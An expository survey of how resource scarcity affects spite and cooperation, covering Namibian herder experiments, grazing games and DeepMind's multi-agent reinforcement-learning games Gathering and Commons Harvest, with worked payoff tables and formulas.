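Temporary exclusion can also deter cheating in a fishery. In the five-user example, a cheat gains 576 in the season he cheats and would lose 720 for each season he was banned. A one-season ban is enough to deter him if the others always catch cheats, but they need a four-season ban if they catch only one in four. A permanent ban is a stronger deterrent, but it gives someone already banned no reason to follow the rules, and an innocent user banned by mistake loses all his future earnings from the fishery.

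The other four users also earn more while the fifth is banned, so they profit from extending his ban or accusing him falsely. The program took no share of the pool, so it gained nothing from a ban. It could also cut someone off at no cost by handing him less, whereas the guards of a real commons, such as a harbour gang, first have to find the intruder's traps.

Koster's players lost only money when the program reduced their shares. When people live on what they take from the resource, a temporary cut can push someone below the survival threshold before he can earn his share back.

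## Herders in southern Namibia, and whether long scarcity makes people harm their neighbours

The laboratory games left open whether people would harm a well-behaved neighbour. In late 2009, Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann gave 120 livestock herders in southern Namibia the chance to do so, in private and at a small cost to themselves. *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior* (2014) reports that herders on poor grazing land took that chance about twice as often as herders on better land nearby. The researchers' earlier working paper, *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013), gives more detail and adds a second game, which measured cooperation.

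### Two grazing areas on different soil

The herders are Nama, an indigenous people who have long kept animals on shared land. Their district, Berseba, gets 50 to 290 millimetres of rain a year, too little for crops. The pastures are common property, and a newcomer needs permission from the traditional authority and from the local users who control the water.

In the west of the district, rocky ground lets rain soak in. Plant growth in this high-yield area was 400 to 800 kilograms per hectare, according to satellite estimates for 1985 to 2007. Further east, the soil changes and growth falls below 100 kilograms per hectare. Both areas have about one person for every five square kilometres, so herders in the low-yield area have far less grass each. Of these herders, 17 per cent called their pasture good or very good, compared with 63 per cent in the high-yield area.

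The researchers held ten six-person sessions in each area, mostly at livestock posts of a few houses. A player's partner therefore lived nearby and probably grazed animals on the same land.

### Paying to shrink a neighbour's payment

In the joy-of-destruction game, the experimenters pair two people at random and give each 10 Namibian dollars. Each may pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 dollars of the other's money. They choose at the same time, play once, and never learn who their partner was. The first figure in each cell is the player's payoff, and the second is the partner's.

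| | Neighbour destroys nothing | Neighbour destroys 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Player destroys nothing | 10, 10 | 5, 9 |
| Player destroys 5 | 9, 5 | 4, 4 |

Nobody receives the destroyed money. Unlike a fisher who drives off a rival, a player who destroys a neighbour's money always ends up 1 dollar worse off, and cannot frighten anyone or prevent later harm by doing it. Destruction in this game is therefore spite, and it isn't a sanction because the neighbour has broken no rule. Players took home 30.50 dollars on average from the whole session, when a day's wage was about 40 dollars.

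In the low-yield area, 24 of the 60 players (40 per cent) destroyed their neighbour's money, compared with 14 of 60 (23 per cent) in the high-yield area. Players in the low-yield area did so 1.7 times as often, so "twice as often" slightly overstates the difference. If the areas did not really differ, chance would produce a gap this large in the predicted direction about 4 times in 100, or in either direction about 8 times in 100. When Prediger and colleagues adjust for herd size, age and other characteristics, the gap shrinks from 17 percentage points to 13 or 14, and in one of these versions it is no longer statistically significant. When they also adjust for what players expected their partner to do, the gap is larger and the statistical evidence for it is stronger.

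The same people also played a public goods game, a standard test of cooperation. In groups of three, each player received 10 dollars and chose how much to put into a common project. Every dollar contributed paid 50 cents to each of the three, so the group gained from contributions, but each member earned the most by giving nothing. Players in the low-yield area gave 4.73 dollars on average and those in the high-yield area gave 4.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The herders who had lived with scarcity therefore cooperated about as much as the others, even though they were more willing to harm a neighbour.

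The order of the games affected cooperation more than the land did. Players gave 5.30 dollars in the public goods game when they played it first, and 3.86 when they had just played the destruction game.

### Getting ahead or getting even

Prediger and colleagues suggest that people who must compete harder for a living are more inclined to see a partner as a competitor, and so care more about how they do compared with him. When pasture is scarce, a neighbour's loss of goats improves a herder's relative position and may also leave more grass for the herder's own animals. That grass could matter a great deal to a herder whose flock is barely large enough to live on. During a severe drought in Namibia, the median goat flock fell from 30 animals to 17, below the 30 to 35 needed for a viable flock. People who have lived with this danger might still act as rivals in a game where they gain nothing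 from a neighbour's loss.

Suppose a player values each dollar of advantage over his neighbour at w dollars. Destroying costs him $1 and the neighbour $5, so it shifts the difference between them by $4 in his favour, whatever the neighbour does. He should therefore destroy whenever w is more than 25 cents. If this is his motive, what he expects the neighbour to do should not affect his choice.

It mattered a great deal. After choosing, players told the experimenters whether they expected their partner to destroy their money. The working paper's percentages correspond to the following numbers of people who destroyed money.

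| Did the player expect to lose money? | Low-yield area | High-yield area |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14 of 15 | 11 of 16 |
| No | 10 of 45 | 3 of 44 |

Most players who expected harm did harm, and most of the others did not. Someone who hates falling behind but has no wish to get ahead would behave this way, because destroying turns 5 against 9 into 4 against 4. Someone who wants to retaliate for an expected injury would do the same, and the game cannot separate the two motives. Some players may also have falsely claimed afterwards that they had expected harm, to excuse what they had done.

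The results are evidence against the rival explanation that scarcity makes people more afraid of each other. Almost the same number of people expected harm in each area, 15 in one and 16 in the other. Of the ten additional people who destroyed in the low-yield area, seven had expected no harm. Neither fear nor revenge explains what those seven did, but a wish to get ahead would, as would enjoyment of hurting someone.

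Behaviour in the public goods game is hard to explain by a steady wish to get ahead. For every dollar a player contributes, he loses 50 cents and each of the other two gains 50 cents, so he falls a dollar behind both. A player who cared enough about his lead to destroy money should therefore contribute nothing. Yet 37 of the 38 players who destroyed money did contribute, and on average they gave slightly more than everyone else. Prediger and colleagues reply that people may care about joint gains when these are possible, and about rank when they are not. That is plausible, but they added this assumption after seeing the results, and they concede that their design cannot reveal motives.

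Another possibility is that some people like to affect what happens to others, whether by helping or harming them. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of joy-of-destruction experiments, use this idea to explain why the same person can be both generous and destructive. The idea alone does not explain why more of these people turned destructive where grass was short.

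Poverty is a less likely explanation. The median herd was smaller in the low-yield area, at 60 small animals or their equivalent, compared with 85 in the high-yield area, but the difference in destruction remained after the researchers controlled for herd size and beliefs. However, herd size is a rough measure of wealth, and the areas also differed in the kinds of livestock people kept. About two-thirds of livestock owners in the high-yield area had cattle, compared with 12 per cent in the low-yield area.

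### What a contrast between two areas can establish

The scarcity stems from the soil, which is good evidence that spiteful herders did not cause it by ruining their own pasture. Nor had the herders recently sorted themselves by temperament, since none of the places in the study had seen migration in the previous ten years and settlers had always needed permission. Older sorting remains possible, however, because families have herded there for generations.

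A harder problem is that the study has 120 people but only two areas. Anything else that differs between east and west, such as distance from a town or the conduct of a past headman, coincides with the difference in grass. The areas are alike in language, ethnicity, religion and government, which rules out several other explanations. But players in the low-yield area also had fewer relatives in their sessions, and 8 per cent of them had a conflict with another player, compared with 2 per cent in the other area. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, and adding more players from the same two areas would not solve the problem of unmeasured ones.

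The contrast therefore shows that people in these two places probably behaved differently, and that their behaviour did not create the shortage. Scarcity is a plausible cause of the difference, but confirming this would take many pairs of villages on either side of similar soil boundaries, with the same gap in most of them.

Even then, the cause might be current hardship rather than long experience of it. The sessions took place at the end of the dry season, when pasture is scarcest, and the low-yield herders may have been under more strain that month. Repeating the game after good rains would help separate the two explanations.

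Prediger and colleagues say their results suggest a higher risk of conflict where resources are scarcer, if destroying a partner's money shows a tendency towards conflict. The district's history gives little support to that interpretation. Anthropological research there has found no conflicts within or between groups for a century. Villagers in every session also denied that there were unsolved disputes, although few people would admit to a feud in front of five neighbours and a foreign researcher. Permission rules and shared work may keep spite from turning into fights in the villages, whereas in the game nobody could find out who had destroyed their money.

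### Ruining the other pasture

An earlier experiment in another part of southern Namibia came closer to a real commons. In *The influence of collective property rights on grazing management*, Vollan, Prediger and Frölich had 60 villagers play a grazing game in groups of five in July 2008. In each round, a player chose one of two imaginary pastures and how heavily to graze it. A good pasture paid 7 tokens for light grazing and 8 for heavy, while a bad one paid 1 or 2. Heavy use by the group turned a pasture bad, and it recovered only after two rounds of almost complete rest.

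After ten rounds, the experimenters assigned two players to pasture A and three to pasture B. Two players alone could not overgraze A, so trespassers were their only concern. In each round the experimenters checked one of the five players at random and took that player's tokens for the round if they were on the wrong pasture. The boundary raised group earnings over ten rounds from 239 tokens to 289, but the gain faded as players kept crossing it.

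Many trespassers stood to gain. When pasture B was bad and pasture A was good, a player from B could expect 6.4 tokens from trespassing, after allowing for the risk of a check, and at most 2 from staying. Players from B trespassed in 28 per cent of these cases, and in 12 per cent when their own pasture was good. An uneven shortage could also encourage trespassing on Maine's lobster grounds.

In four trespasses, however, players left a good pasture A, where they would have earned 8 tokens, to graze on a bad pasture B for an expected 1.6. In one session a player did this twice, each time just as B was about to recover, and kept it bad for five rounds. The three players on B had not trespassed beforehand, so this was not revenge. The player had also recorded the tokens correctly, so confusion is unlikely.

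Vollan and colleagues think the player may have enjoyed lowering other people's earnings. They reject the explanation that the player wanted to get ahead, because staying on A would have served that aim better. That is true for a single round but not for the rounds that followed. A trespass at that moment delays B's recovery by two rounds, during which each of B's three users earns almost nothing instead of the 7 tokens a round they might have earned. The trespasser gives up 6.4 tokens on average and each victim loses up to 14, so the trespasser does pull ahead. But trespassing was a foolish way to protect pasture A, since players with a ruined pasture were more likely to invade.

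The players who made these four choices already had the better land, which the experimenters had given them because they had grazed most heavily before. Scarcity did not drive their choices. These were also only four of 76 trespasses, so the experiment is better evidence that people cross boundaries for gain than that they do it out of spite.

### When scarcity changes nothing, or helps

The closest match to the Berseba result in Jeon and Mago's review is a study from Zaatari, a camp for Syrian refugees in Jordan. Refugees in districts with fewer facilities were more likely to destroy another person's payment, especially if that person came from a different district. Here too, the places compared may differ in other ways.

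An Ethiopian experiment avoided that problem and found the opposite. In *Irrigation Water Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior*, Gebretsadik (2019) randomly assigned 192 heads of farming households to a game in which water was either scarce or abundant, then asked whether they would damage another player's irrigated field. Fewer were willing when water was scarce. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed beforehand, but the game was hypothetical and the scarcity lasted only as long as the game. The question also described the damage as a way for players to maximise their own benefit, so the experiment did not separate spite from self-interest.

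In western China, long scarcity went with more cooperation. Nie and Yang (2018), in *Resource Scarcity and Cooperation*, compared villages in one irrigation district whose water quotas date from the 1960s. Villages with less water relative to their land kept their canals cleaner, coordinated their crops more and gave more in a public goods game. Nie and Yang argue that water shortage forces farmers to work together, and that the habit spreads to other dealings. This explanation would fit both China and Namibia, because canals carry little water unless many people clean them, while grass grows without anyone's help. The studies do not contradict each other in any case, because Nie and Yang measured cooperation, not willingness to harm.

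Other researchers have followed the same people through lean and plentiful times, so that differences between places don't affect the comparison. In *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms*, Bartoš tested Afghan subsistence farmers in a lean season and after the harvest. They shared as much when food was short, but were much less willing to enforce sharing on others. The inspectors in Ostrom's Japanese village were lenient in the same way when they kept quiet about stolen wood during the depression. In Boonmanunt's *Poverty negates the impact of social norms on cheating*, 568 Thai rice farmers cheated no more before the harvest, when they were poor, than after it, but reminding them of the social norm reduced cheating only after the harvest.

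Scarcity can also lead people to treat outsiders more like insiders. AgriLife Today's *Cheater, cheater* (2019) describes an experiment in which Guatemalan coffee farmers gave the same amount of money to their own group and to strangers when times were hard. Scarcity had no significant effect on how much they cheated for themselves.

Fear has a larger effect than scarcity in some of the experiments that Jeon and Mago review. In a game by Abbink and de Haan, a player could pay to disable a partner, wiping out the partner's earnings and ability to strike back. When both players could do this, 78 per cent of them did, but when only one could, nobody did. Striking first protected the attacker, so it could be useful even though it earned no money.

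Small changes in procedure also affect how often people destroy money. In an experiment with 480 people in rural Namibia, Vorlaufer found that between 16 and 30 per cent did so, depending on how well the experiment hid their choice. That range is almost as wide as the gap between the two grazing areas. In another experiment, Müller and colleagues described the money as a group's joint property, and destruction fell almost to zero. The Berseba herders share their pasture, but in the game each received a private 10 dollars.

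## Gathering, with two learning agents, scarce apples and a disabling beam

The Berseba herders always lost money by hurting a neighbour, so their choices could reveal spite. In the computer game Gathering, a player can gain by hurting its rival, and the two players are programs with no past quarrels and no built-in feelings about each other. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues designed the game at the AI company DeepMind to find out whether such programs would learn to attack when food ran short, and described it in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Their experiments began a line of research on learning agents that compete for a resource. The agents were very simple by today's standards, but researchers still use the game and the paper's definitions.

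### Apples, a beam and no reward for hitting

Each agent moves around a grid and earns one point for every apple it collects. Each collected apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. An agent can also fire a beam in the direction it faces, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. The experimenters varied the regrowth time and how long a removal lasted. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and at each step an agent can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire or stand still.

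A hit does not directly change either agent's score. The victim only misses the apples it could have collected while it was away, and the attacker loses the time it spent chasing and aiming. Firing can therefore raise an agent's score only by leaving it more apples to collect.

Gathering is a Markov game, which has a set of possible situations, called states, and a list of actions for each player. One rule gives the odds of each possible next state, and another gives each player's reward. Both rules depend only on the current state and the actions all players take in it. In Gathering, the state includes where the agents are and which apples have grown back. Each agent sees only part of the state, 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side.

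The agents learned by a method called Q-learning. For each state s and action a, an agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the points it will earn from then on if it takes that action and plays as well as it can afterwards. Later points count for less. With the usual discount factor, γ = 0.99, a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now. The agent corrects its estimates by this rule:

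new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and α, the learning rate, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose an agent puts the value of firing at 5. It fires, earns nothing, and is now alone among the apples, where its best action has a value of 8, discounted to 7.92. The term in brackets is 0 + 7.92 − 5 = 2.92, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate for firing rises to about 5.3, even though firing has never earned a reward directly. Later updates also raise the estimated value of the turn or step that brought the rival into the line of fire.

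The agents could see far too many scenes to keep a separate estimate for each, so a small neural network produced the estimates. It trained on a store of 100,000 recent experiences. The agents began by acting at random, and the share of random actions gradually fell to a tenth.

Each agent treated the other as part of its surroundings. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is correct when the other player's behaviour is fixed, but not when that player is also learning. Q-learning's usual guarantee of finding the best behaviour therefore does not hold in Gathering, and the agents may not reach a Nash equilibrium. Leibo and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to study how such learners would come to behave rather than how they should.

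### Slow regrowth and long removals

After 40 million steps of training, or 40,000 episodes, the agents fired more often where apples grew back more slowly and where a hit removed an agent from play for longer. These differences appeared early in training, and where further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) explain in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's plain-language summary, that tagging a rival gives an agent time alone with the scarce apples. The value of that time depends on how fast one agent can pick. In an example with invented numbers, an agent can pick at most 20 apples in 100 steps. Removing the rival takes 10 steps of chasing and aiming and gives the attacker 25 steps alone.

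| Apples the field can grow in 100 steps | Each of two agents picks | One agent alone picks | Extra apples from 25 steps alone | Apples missed while aiming | Net gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 30 | 15 | 20 | 1.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

At 40 apples, both agents are picking as fast as they can, so neither gains from the other's absence, however long it lasts. The trained agents likewise did not learn to attack in the richest fields. At 30 apples, removing the other agent for 50 steps would turn the small loss into a gain of 1, which matches the finding that agents fired more when removals lasted longer.

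In the five-user fishery, by contrast, a shortage made attacks less worthwhile because the loss from fighting was fixed. An attacker in Gathering loses only time, which is worth little when there are few apples to pick. If each attack also did the attacker one apple's worth of damage, attacking would be worthwhile at 20 apples but not at 10 or 40. Aggression would then peak at a moderate shortage, just as sunbirds hold territories only when nectar is neither too scarce nor too plentiful. The finding that scarcity leads to conflict therefore depends partly on the beam not harming the agent that fires it.

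The effect of removal time has a parallel in the much larger simulation described in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), where a full-strength attack killed its victim at once. When the researchers halved the damage, agents attacked less often, and a smaller share of their attacks killed. The population grew, and agents spent more time moving and eating.

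### From learned behaviour to a payoff table

Game theorists usually describe a social dilemma as a single choice between cooperating and defecting. No single action in Gathering amounts to either. An agent is peaceful or aggressive because of its policy, the rule by which it picks actions from what it sees. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the usual test to whole policies. The test uses four payoffs:

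- R, what each player earns if both cooperate
- P, what each earns if both defect
- T, what a defector earns against a cooperator
- S, what that cooperator earns

The game is a social dilemma if it satisfies four inequalities:

1. R > P, so both prefer cooperating to fighting.
2. R > S, so a cooperator prefers a partner who cooperates too.
3. 2R > T + S, so cooperating beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
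4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

T > R represents greed, the temptation to exploit a cooperator. P > S represents fear, because a player facing a defector does better by defecting too. Three standard games satisfy the first three conditions and differ in the fourth.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
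| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if it contains cooperative and defecting policies whose long-run payoffs pass this test from at least one starting state.

To find the payoffs in Gathering, the researchers took peaceful policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. They then matched these policies against each other for one episode at a time. Two peaceful agents gave a value for R, two aggressive agents gave a value for P, and a mixed pair gave values for T and S. They repeated the matches until the averages settled, and did this for each combination of regrowth and removal time.

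Some combinations produced no dilemma, and most of the rest produced a prisoner's dilemma. Greed is present because an aggressive agent can remove a peaceful one and gather apples alone. Fear is present because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never has time alone, whereas two aggressive agents keep removing each other, so each has some.

The two sets of policies differ in more than their use of the beam, however. An agent that learned among plentiful apples may search badly when they are sparse, and it has had little practice at dodging. Its low score against an aggressive rival could therefore reflect poor searching or dodging as well as restraint. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of test games for learning agents, uses a cleaner comparison. It trains cooperators on the group's common reward and defectors on their own rewards, so the two need not learn with different supplies of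 apples.

### Patience, experience and network size

Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives later rewards more weight, attacked more. An attack takes time now and brings apples later. If an agent gives up one apple to attack and gains two 25 steps later, those two are worth 1.56 apples now at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 0.55 at 0.95, so only the more patient agent gains by attacking.

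Patience has the opposite effect when defection brings the immediate gain. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed a game in which helping a partner costs c and gives the partner a benefit. The benefit is b<sub>A</sub> in a healthy environment and b<sub>B</sub> in a degraded one. Any defection degrades the environment for the next round, and joint cooperation restores it. Learners can keep cooperating in both states if

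γ > c / (b<sub>A</sub> − b<sub>B</sub>)

If c is 2 and the benefits are 6 and 2, a defector saves 2 now and loses 4 in the next round, so cooperation is stable at any discount factor above one half. A patient fisher may therefore have more reason both to spare the fish and to get rid of the other boats.

A larger store of experience reduced attacks in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues think extra experience helps an agent dodge the beam more than aim it. Alternatively, a larger store may slow an agent's adjustment to its rival's current behavior because it keeps older episodes in which the rival behaved differently.

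Agents with larger neural networks attacked more. The researchers think this is because attacking is harder to learn than gathering, since an agent must track its rival to hit it but can pick apples while almost ignoring it. An agent with a small network may therefore be peaceful because it never learned to fight well, even where fighting would get it more apples. This makes DeepMind's summary too generous in presenting the trained agents as an approximation to the rational actor of economics. The researchers are more careful in their paper, where they claim to model only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit".

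The paper's second game, Wolfpack, shows that greater capacity does not always favour defection. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The idea is that two wolves can better protect the carcass from scavengers. The wolves learned two ways of hunting together. Sometimes they met first and then chased the prey, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other.

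In Wolfpack, larger networks led to fewer lone captures. Hunting alone takes no coordination, so here cooperation is the harder skill. More patient wolves hunted alone more often, and wolves with more stored experience did so less. Patience and stored experience affected cooperation in the same direction in both games, but the effect of network size reversed. Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so a payoff table alone would not have predicted this. However, the researchers compared only two network sizes and inferred the reason for the reversal afterwards. They could have tested it by making the beam easier to aim, which should have brought the small networks' rate of attack closer to that of the large ones.

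A second wolf also raises the first wolf's return, whereas a second apple picker can only lower the first picker's. Scarcity may affect the two kinds of resource quite differently, as the contrast between Chinese canals and Namibian grass suggested.

### What the beam counts leave open

The measure of aggression in Gathering is the number of times an agent fires, divided by the time both agents are on the field. It includes misses and shots in self-defence. When apples are scarce, an agent with none to pick loses nothing by firing at random, so some of the extra firing could be something other than aggression.

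Dividing by the number of steps the rival is present also means that longer removals raise the measured aggression even if agents fire no more often, unless the count leaves out shots fired while the rival is away. For example, an agent that fires 50 times in a 1,000-step episode scores 0.05 if its rival is present throughout, but 0.10 if the rival is away for half of it. Counting removals, or the apples an attacker gains from them, would be more informative.

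With only two players, the attacker also gets the whole benefit of removing its rival, as in the fishery once only two users are left. This case favours aggression most, and no newcomer ever takes the rival's place.

The agents could not talk, and each chose its action from its current view, so they could not keep agreements or retaliate for earlier actions. Memory can change the outcome. In a repeated game, Geng and colleagues let each learner see what both players had done in the previous round. Learners that gave enough weight to future rewards often settled on a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, which is to cooperate if both players made the same choice in the last round and defect if they made different ones. The rule punishes a player who defects alone but lets the pair return to cooperation.

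*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) later tested more capable programs on Gathering. The language models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a program and revised it three times. Each program controlled all ten agents on a larger map, so the programs did not compete with each other. When the only feedback was the average score, the models wrote elaborate combat routines. When they also received measures of equality, sustainability and peace, they wrote programs that divided the field into territories and did not attack.

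The average scores hardly differed, at 3.47 and 3.53 apples per step for the whole group with Claude, and 4.58 and 4.59 with Gemini. A simple program that never fired and always went for the nearest apple scored 1.29, so coordination mattered far more than not firing. Every agent ran the same program and the models had to maximise the average, so an attack only moved apples from one copy to another. The combat routines therefore cannot have come from rivalry between agents. The models may have written them because the rules described a beam and the programming tools included a function for aiming it.

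The biggest difference between Gathering and a real commons is that Gathering's apples always grow back on schedule, however many the agents have eaten. The agents therefore cannot overharvest, and an agent can count as cooperative without limiting how many apples it takes. The two agents compete over a flow of apples and have no stock to protect. Commons Harvest, which DeepMind researchers studied later the same year, adds such a stock.

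### Equal agents in unequal roles

One of two identical learners can become more aggressive than the other. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two Q-learning agents to cross a grid on conflicting paths. Each agent received a reward for reaching the far side, a small penalty for every step and a large penalty for a collision. One learned to go straight across, and the other to step aside or wait. Their starting positions were symmetric, and the agent that happened to find the reward first became the one that went straight.

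Reddi and Vinnicombe compare this to the hawk-dove game from biology, which has the same structure as Chicken. A hawk fights for a resource and a dove gives way. But their agents had no food to compete for and no way to attack, so the "hawk" was only claiming the right of way. In their payoff table, an agent that yields earns the same whether or not the other yields too, so R equals S and the second inequality fails. If going straight earns 10 and yielding earns 8, the pair earns 18 when one yields and 16 when both do. The pair does best when only one yields, so this is a problem of deciding who goes first rather than a social dilemma.

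In an earlier experiment, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to groups. For *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they trained 300 populations of six agents, which met in random pairs to play Chicken and could see only whom they faced. A hawk earned 5 against a dove, and the dove lost 2. Two hawks lost 10 each, and two doves earned nothing. The agents formed stable pecking orders, and the 300 populations produced 248 different ones, so chance largely determined an agent's rank. Again, a pair earns more when one agent submits (3 in total) than when both play dove (0), so the third inequality fails.

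Such roles make it harder to judge exclusion by counting attacks. If a Gathering agent learned to keep away from an aggressive rival, the rival could fire its beam less often and still get most of the apples. In the lobster example, too, outsiders stayed off defended ground without anyone cutting their traps.

Strength can also decide who dominates. In *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives* (2025), simulated fish of different sizes learned to search for food and could bite each other. Larger fish bit smaller ones more, won more of these encounters and ate more. The more the fish differed in size, the more unequal their shares of food were, but that alone does not show how much of the larger fish's extra food came from biting.

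The original definition of a sequential social dilemma gives both players the same four payoffs. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) let the payoffs differ, so that each agent can face its own dilemma even if one always does worse than the other. They found that rewarding agents for equal scores during training can backfire in such games, because a disadvantaged agent may learn to defect to narrow the gap, even when the other agent is cooperating fully.

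## Commons Harvest, with twelve learning agents, depletion and private territories

The two agents in Gathering could not ruin their food supply, because every apple grew back on schedule. Later in 2017, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, also at DeepMind, put twelve learning agents in a field where an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. They called it the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, but most later researchers call it Harvest or Commons Harvest. The agents first stripped the field bare. After more training they kept it productive, but they also attacked each other more and more.

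### Apples that need neighbours

Each agent earns one point per apple, and the field returns to its starting state after about 1,000 steps. At every step, an empty place has a chance of growing a new apple, which depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it:

- no apples: 0
- one or two: 0.01
- three or four: 0.05
- more than four: 0.1

An apple therefore takes 10 steps on average to regrow in a place with five apples around it, and 100 steps in a place with one. The table shows how much an isolated patch would yield if it had room for five apples, all within two squares of each other, and the harvesters always kept a given number of apples on it.

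| Apples left standing | Empty places | Chance that each regrows per step | Yield over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 30 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 40 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with the patch to itself does best by always leaving three apples. This brings it about 100 apples over an episode, compared with five if it takes all five at once. But when a second agent is about to strip the patch, the first gains nothing by holding back and may as well take the last apple.

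An agent hit by another's beam leaves the game for 25 steps. As in Gathering, the hit changes neither agent's score and takes only the attacker's time. People in the laboratory token experiments could instead pay to fine each other. Perolat and colleagues consider the beam more realistic because it acts within the game and not just on the scores. One of the paper's NIPS reviewers (2017) could not see why, and thought the two methods simply gave the agents different incentives. The difference matters for a commons because the beam, unlike a fine, stops its target from collecting.

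### Four measures of a group

An agent's score can rise because it harvests better or because it takes more from the others, so Perolat and colleagues used four measures of the whole group, including efficiency, sustainability and peace. Efficiency is the number of apples the group collects per step. Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. It is about 500 if they collect evenly through 1,000 steps, and about 100 if they take everything evenly over the first 200. Peace is the average number of agents in play, which is twelve if no agent is hit.

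Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of how unevenly a population shares its income:

equality = 1 − D ÷ (2 × N × total apples)

Here N is the number of agents, and D is the sum of the differences between every pair of agents' apple counts, with each pair counted twice. The following example applies the measure to four agents that collect a total of 100 apples.

| Apples per agent | D | Equality |
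|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 1 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 200 | 0.75 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 400 | 0.5 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 600 | 0.25 |

The lowest possible equality score is 1/N, or about 0.08 for twelve agents. The score does not depend on how much there is to share, so four agents with one apple each also score 1. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), every kind of agent tended to score high on equality in Harvest, including those that depleted the apples.

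### Plenty, collapse and recovery

A single agent learned to harvest a small field sustainably, even though an agent moving at random would sometimes strip it. With twelve agents on a larger field, training went through three phases.

Apples stayed plentiful for roughly the first 900 episodes. The agents at first moved at random and picked apples when they came across them, which left enough apples for more to grow. They found no benefit in the beam and soon stopped using it, so peace rose.

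Then they became good at finding apples. From about episode 900, they headed for the densest patches and harvested as fast as they could. At the height of the collapse, they had picked every apple by the middle of an episode, and none could grow back. They collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they moved at random.

*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar loss in a model without a beam. In the model, 448 producers and 192 free riders learned to move around a ring towards places rich in a resource that the producers made. When both types learned at the same rate, the group's welfare was 1,977, compared with 2,199 under random movement. Total production was the same wherever the agents went, so they mostly crowded each other by gathering in the same spots. Penalizing each agent during training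 for the crowding it caused recovered much of the loss.

In Commons Harvest, recovery began at about episode 1,500 without any charge. Where apples were very scarce, agents learned to hit a rival and take the apples it would have taken. With more training, they also attacked where apples were less scarce, and eventually where there were plenty. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their starting levels. The apples now lasted through the whole episode.

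These agents therefore learned to attack under a scarcity they had created themselves, but they kept attacking after the apples came back. They may have done so because a rival in a full patch threatens a whole episode's yield, rather than the apple or two at stake in a bare one. Removing a rival was also worth more on richer ground in the five-user fishery. Alternatively, the agents may have become better shots, so that attacking took less time away from harvesting. The training curves fit both explanations.

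### Fewer harvesters at a time

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a drop in the number of agents harvesting. If the twelve agents score 120 hits in 1,000 steps, and each hit removes one agent for 25 steps, an average of nine agents are harvesting at any time. The apples then have more time to regrow, and the remaining agents can harvest freely with less risk of destroying a patch.

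The researchers also trained agents without the beam. Sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often emptied the field before the episode ended. This is good evidence that the beam preserved apples, but weaker evidence that it did so by reducing the number of agents in the field. Agents also harvest less while they are chasing and aiming, and they may avoid patches where a rival is likely to hit them. Removing agents at random for 25 steps at a time would show how much of the recovery comes from having fewer agents in the field.

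### One armed agent, and rooms with a door

The researchers ran a version in which only one of the twelve agents could fire, to see whether it would take part of the field for itself. The armed agent learned to hold a small territory and keep the others out. It moved over less ground than they did and collected more apples. It generally kept its own patch healthy, while the others depleted the rest of the field.

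The armed agent was in effect a sole owner, and could leave apples unpicked because nobody else would take them. But its neighbours had no weapons, whereas a lobster gang has to defend its territory against men who can also cut traps. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether equally armed agents would divide a field between them.

The researchers studied equally armed agents on four other maps. Three had walls around four regions of apples, and the fourth had the same apples without the walls. For each map, they tracked the later scores of the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes.

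| Map | How easily one agent can guard a region | Early leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One entrance to each region | Easily | Faded with training |
| One entrance to each region, and one region richer | Easily | Lasted |
| Three entrances to each region | With difficulty | None |
| No walls | With most difficulty | None |

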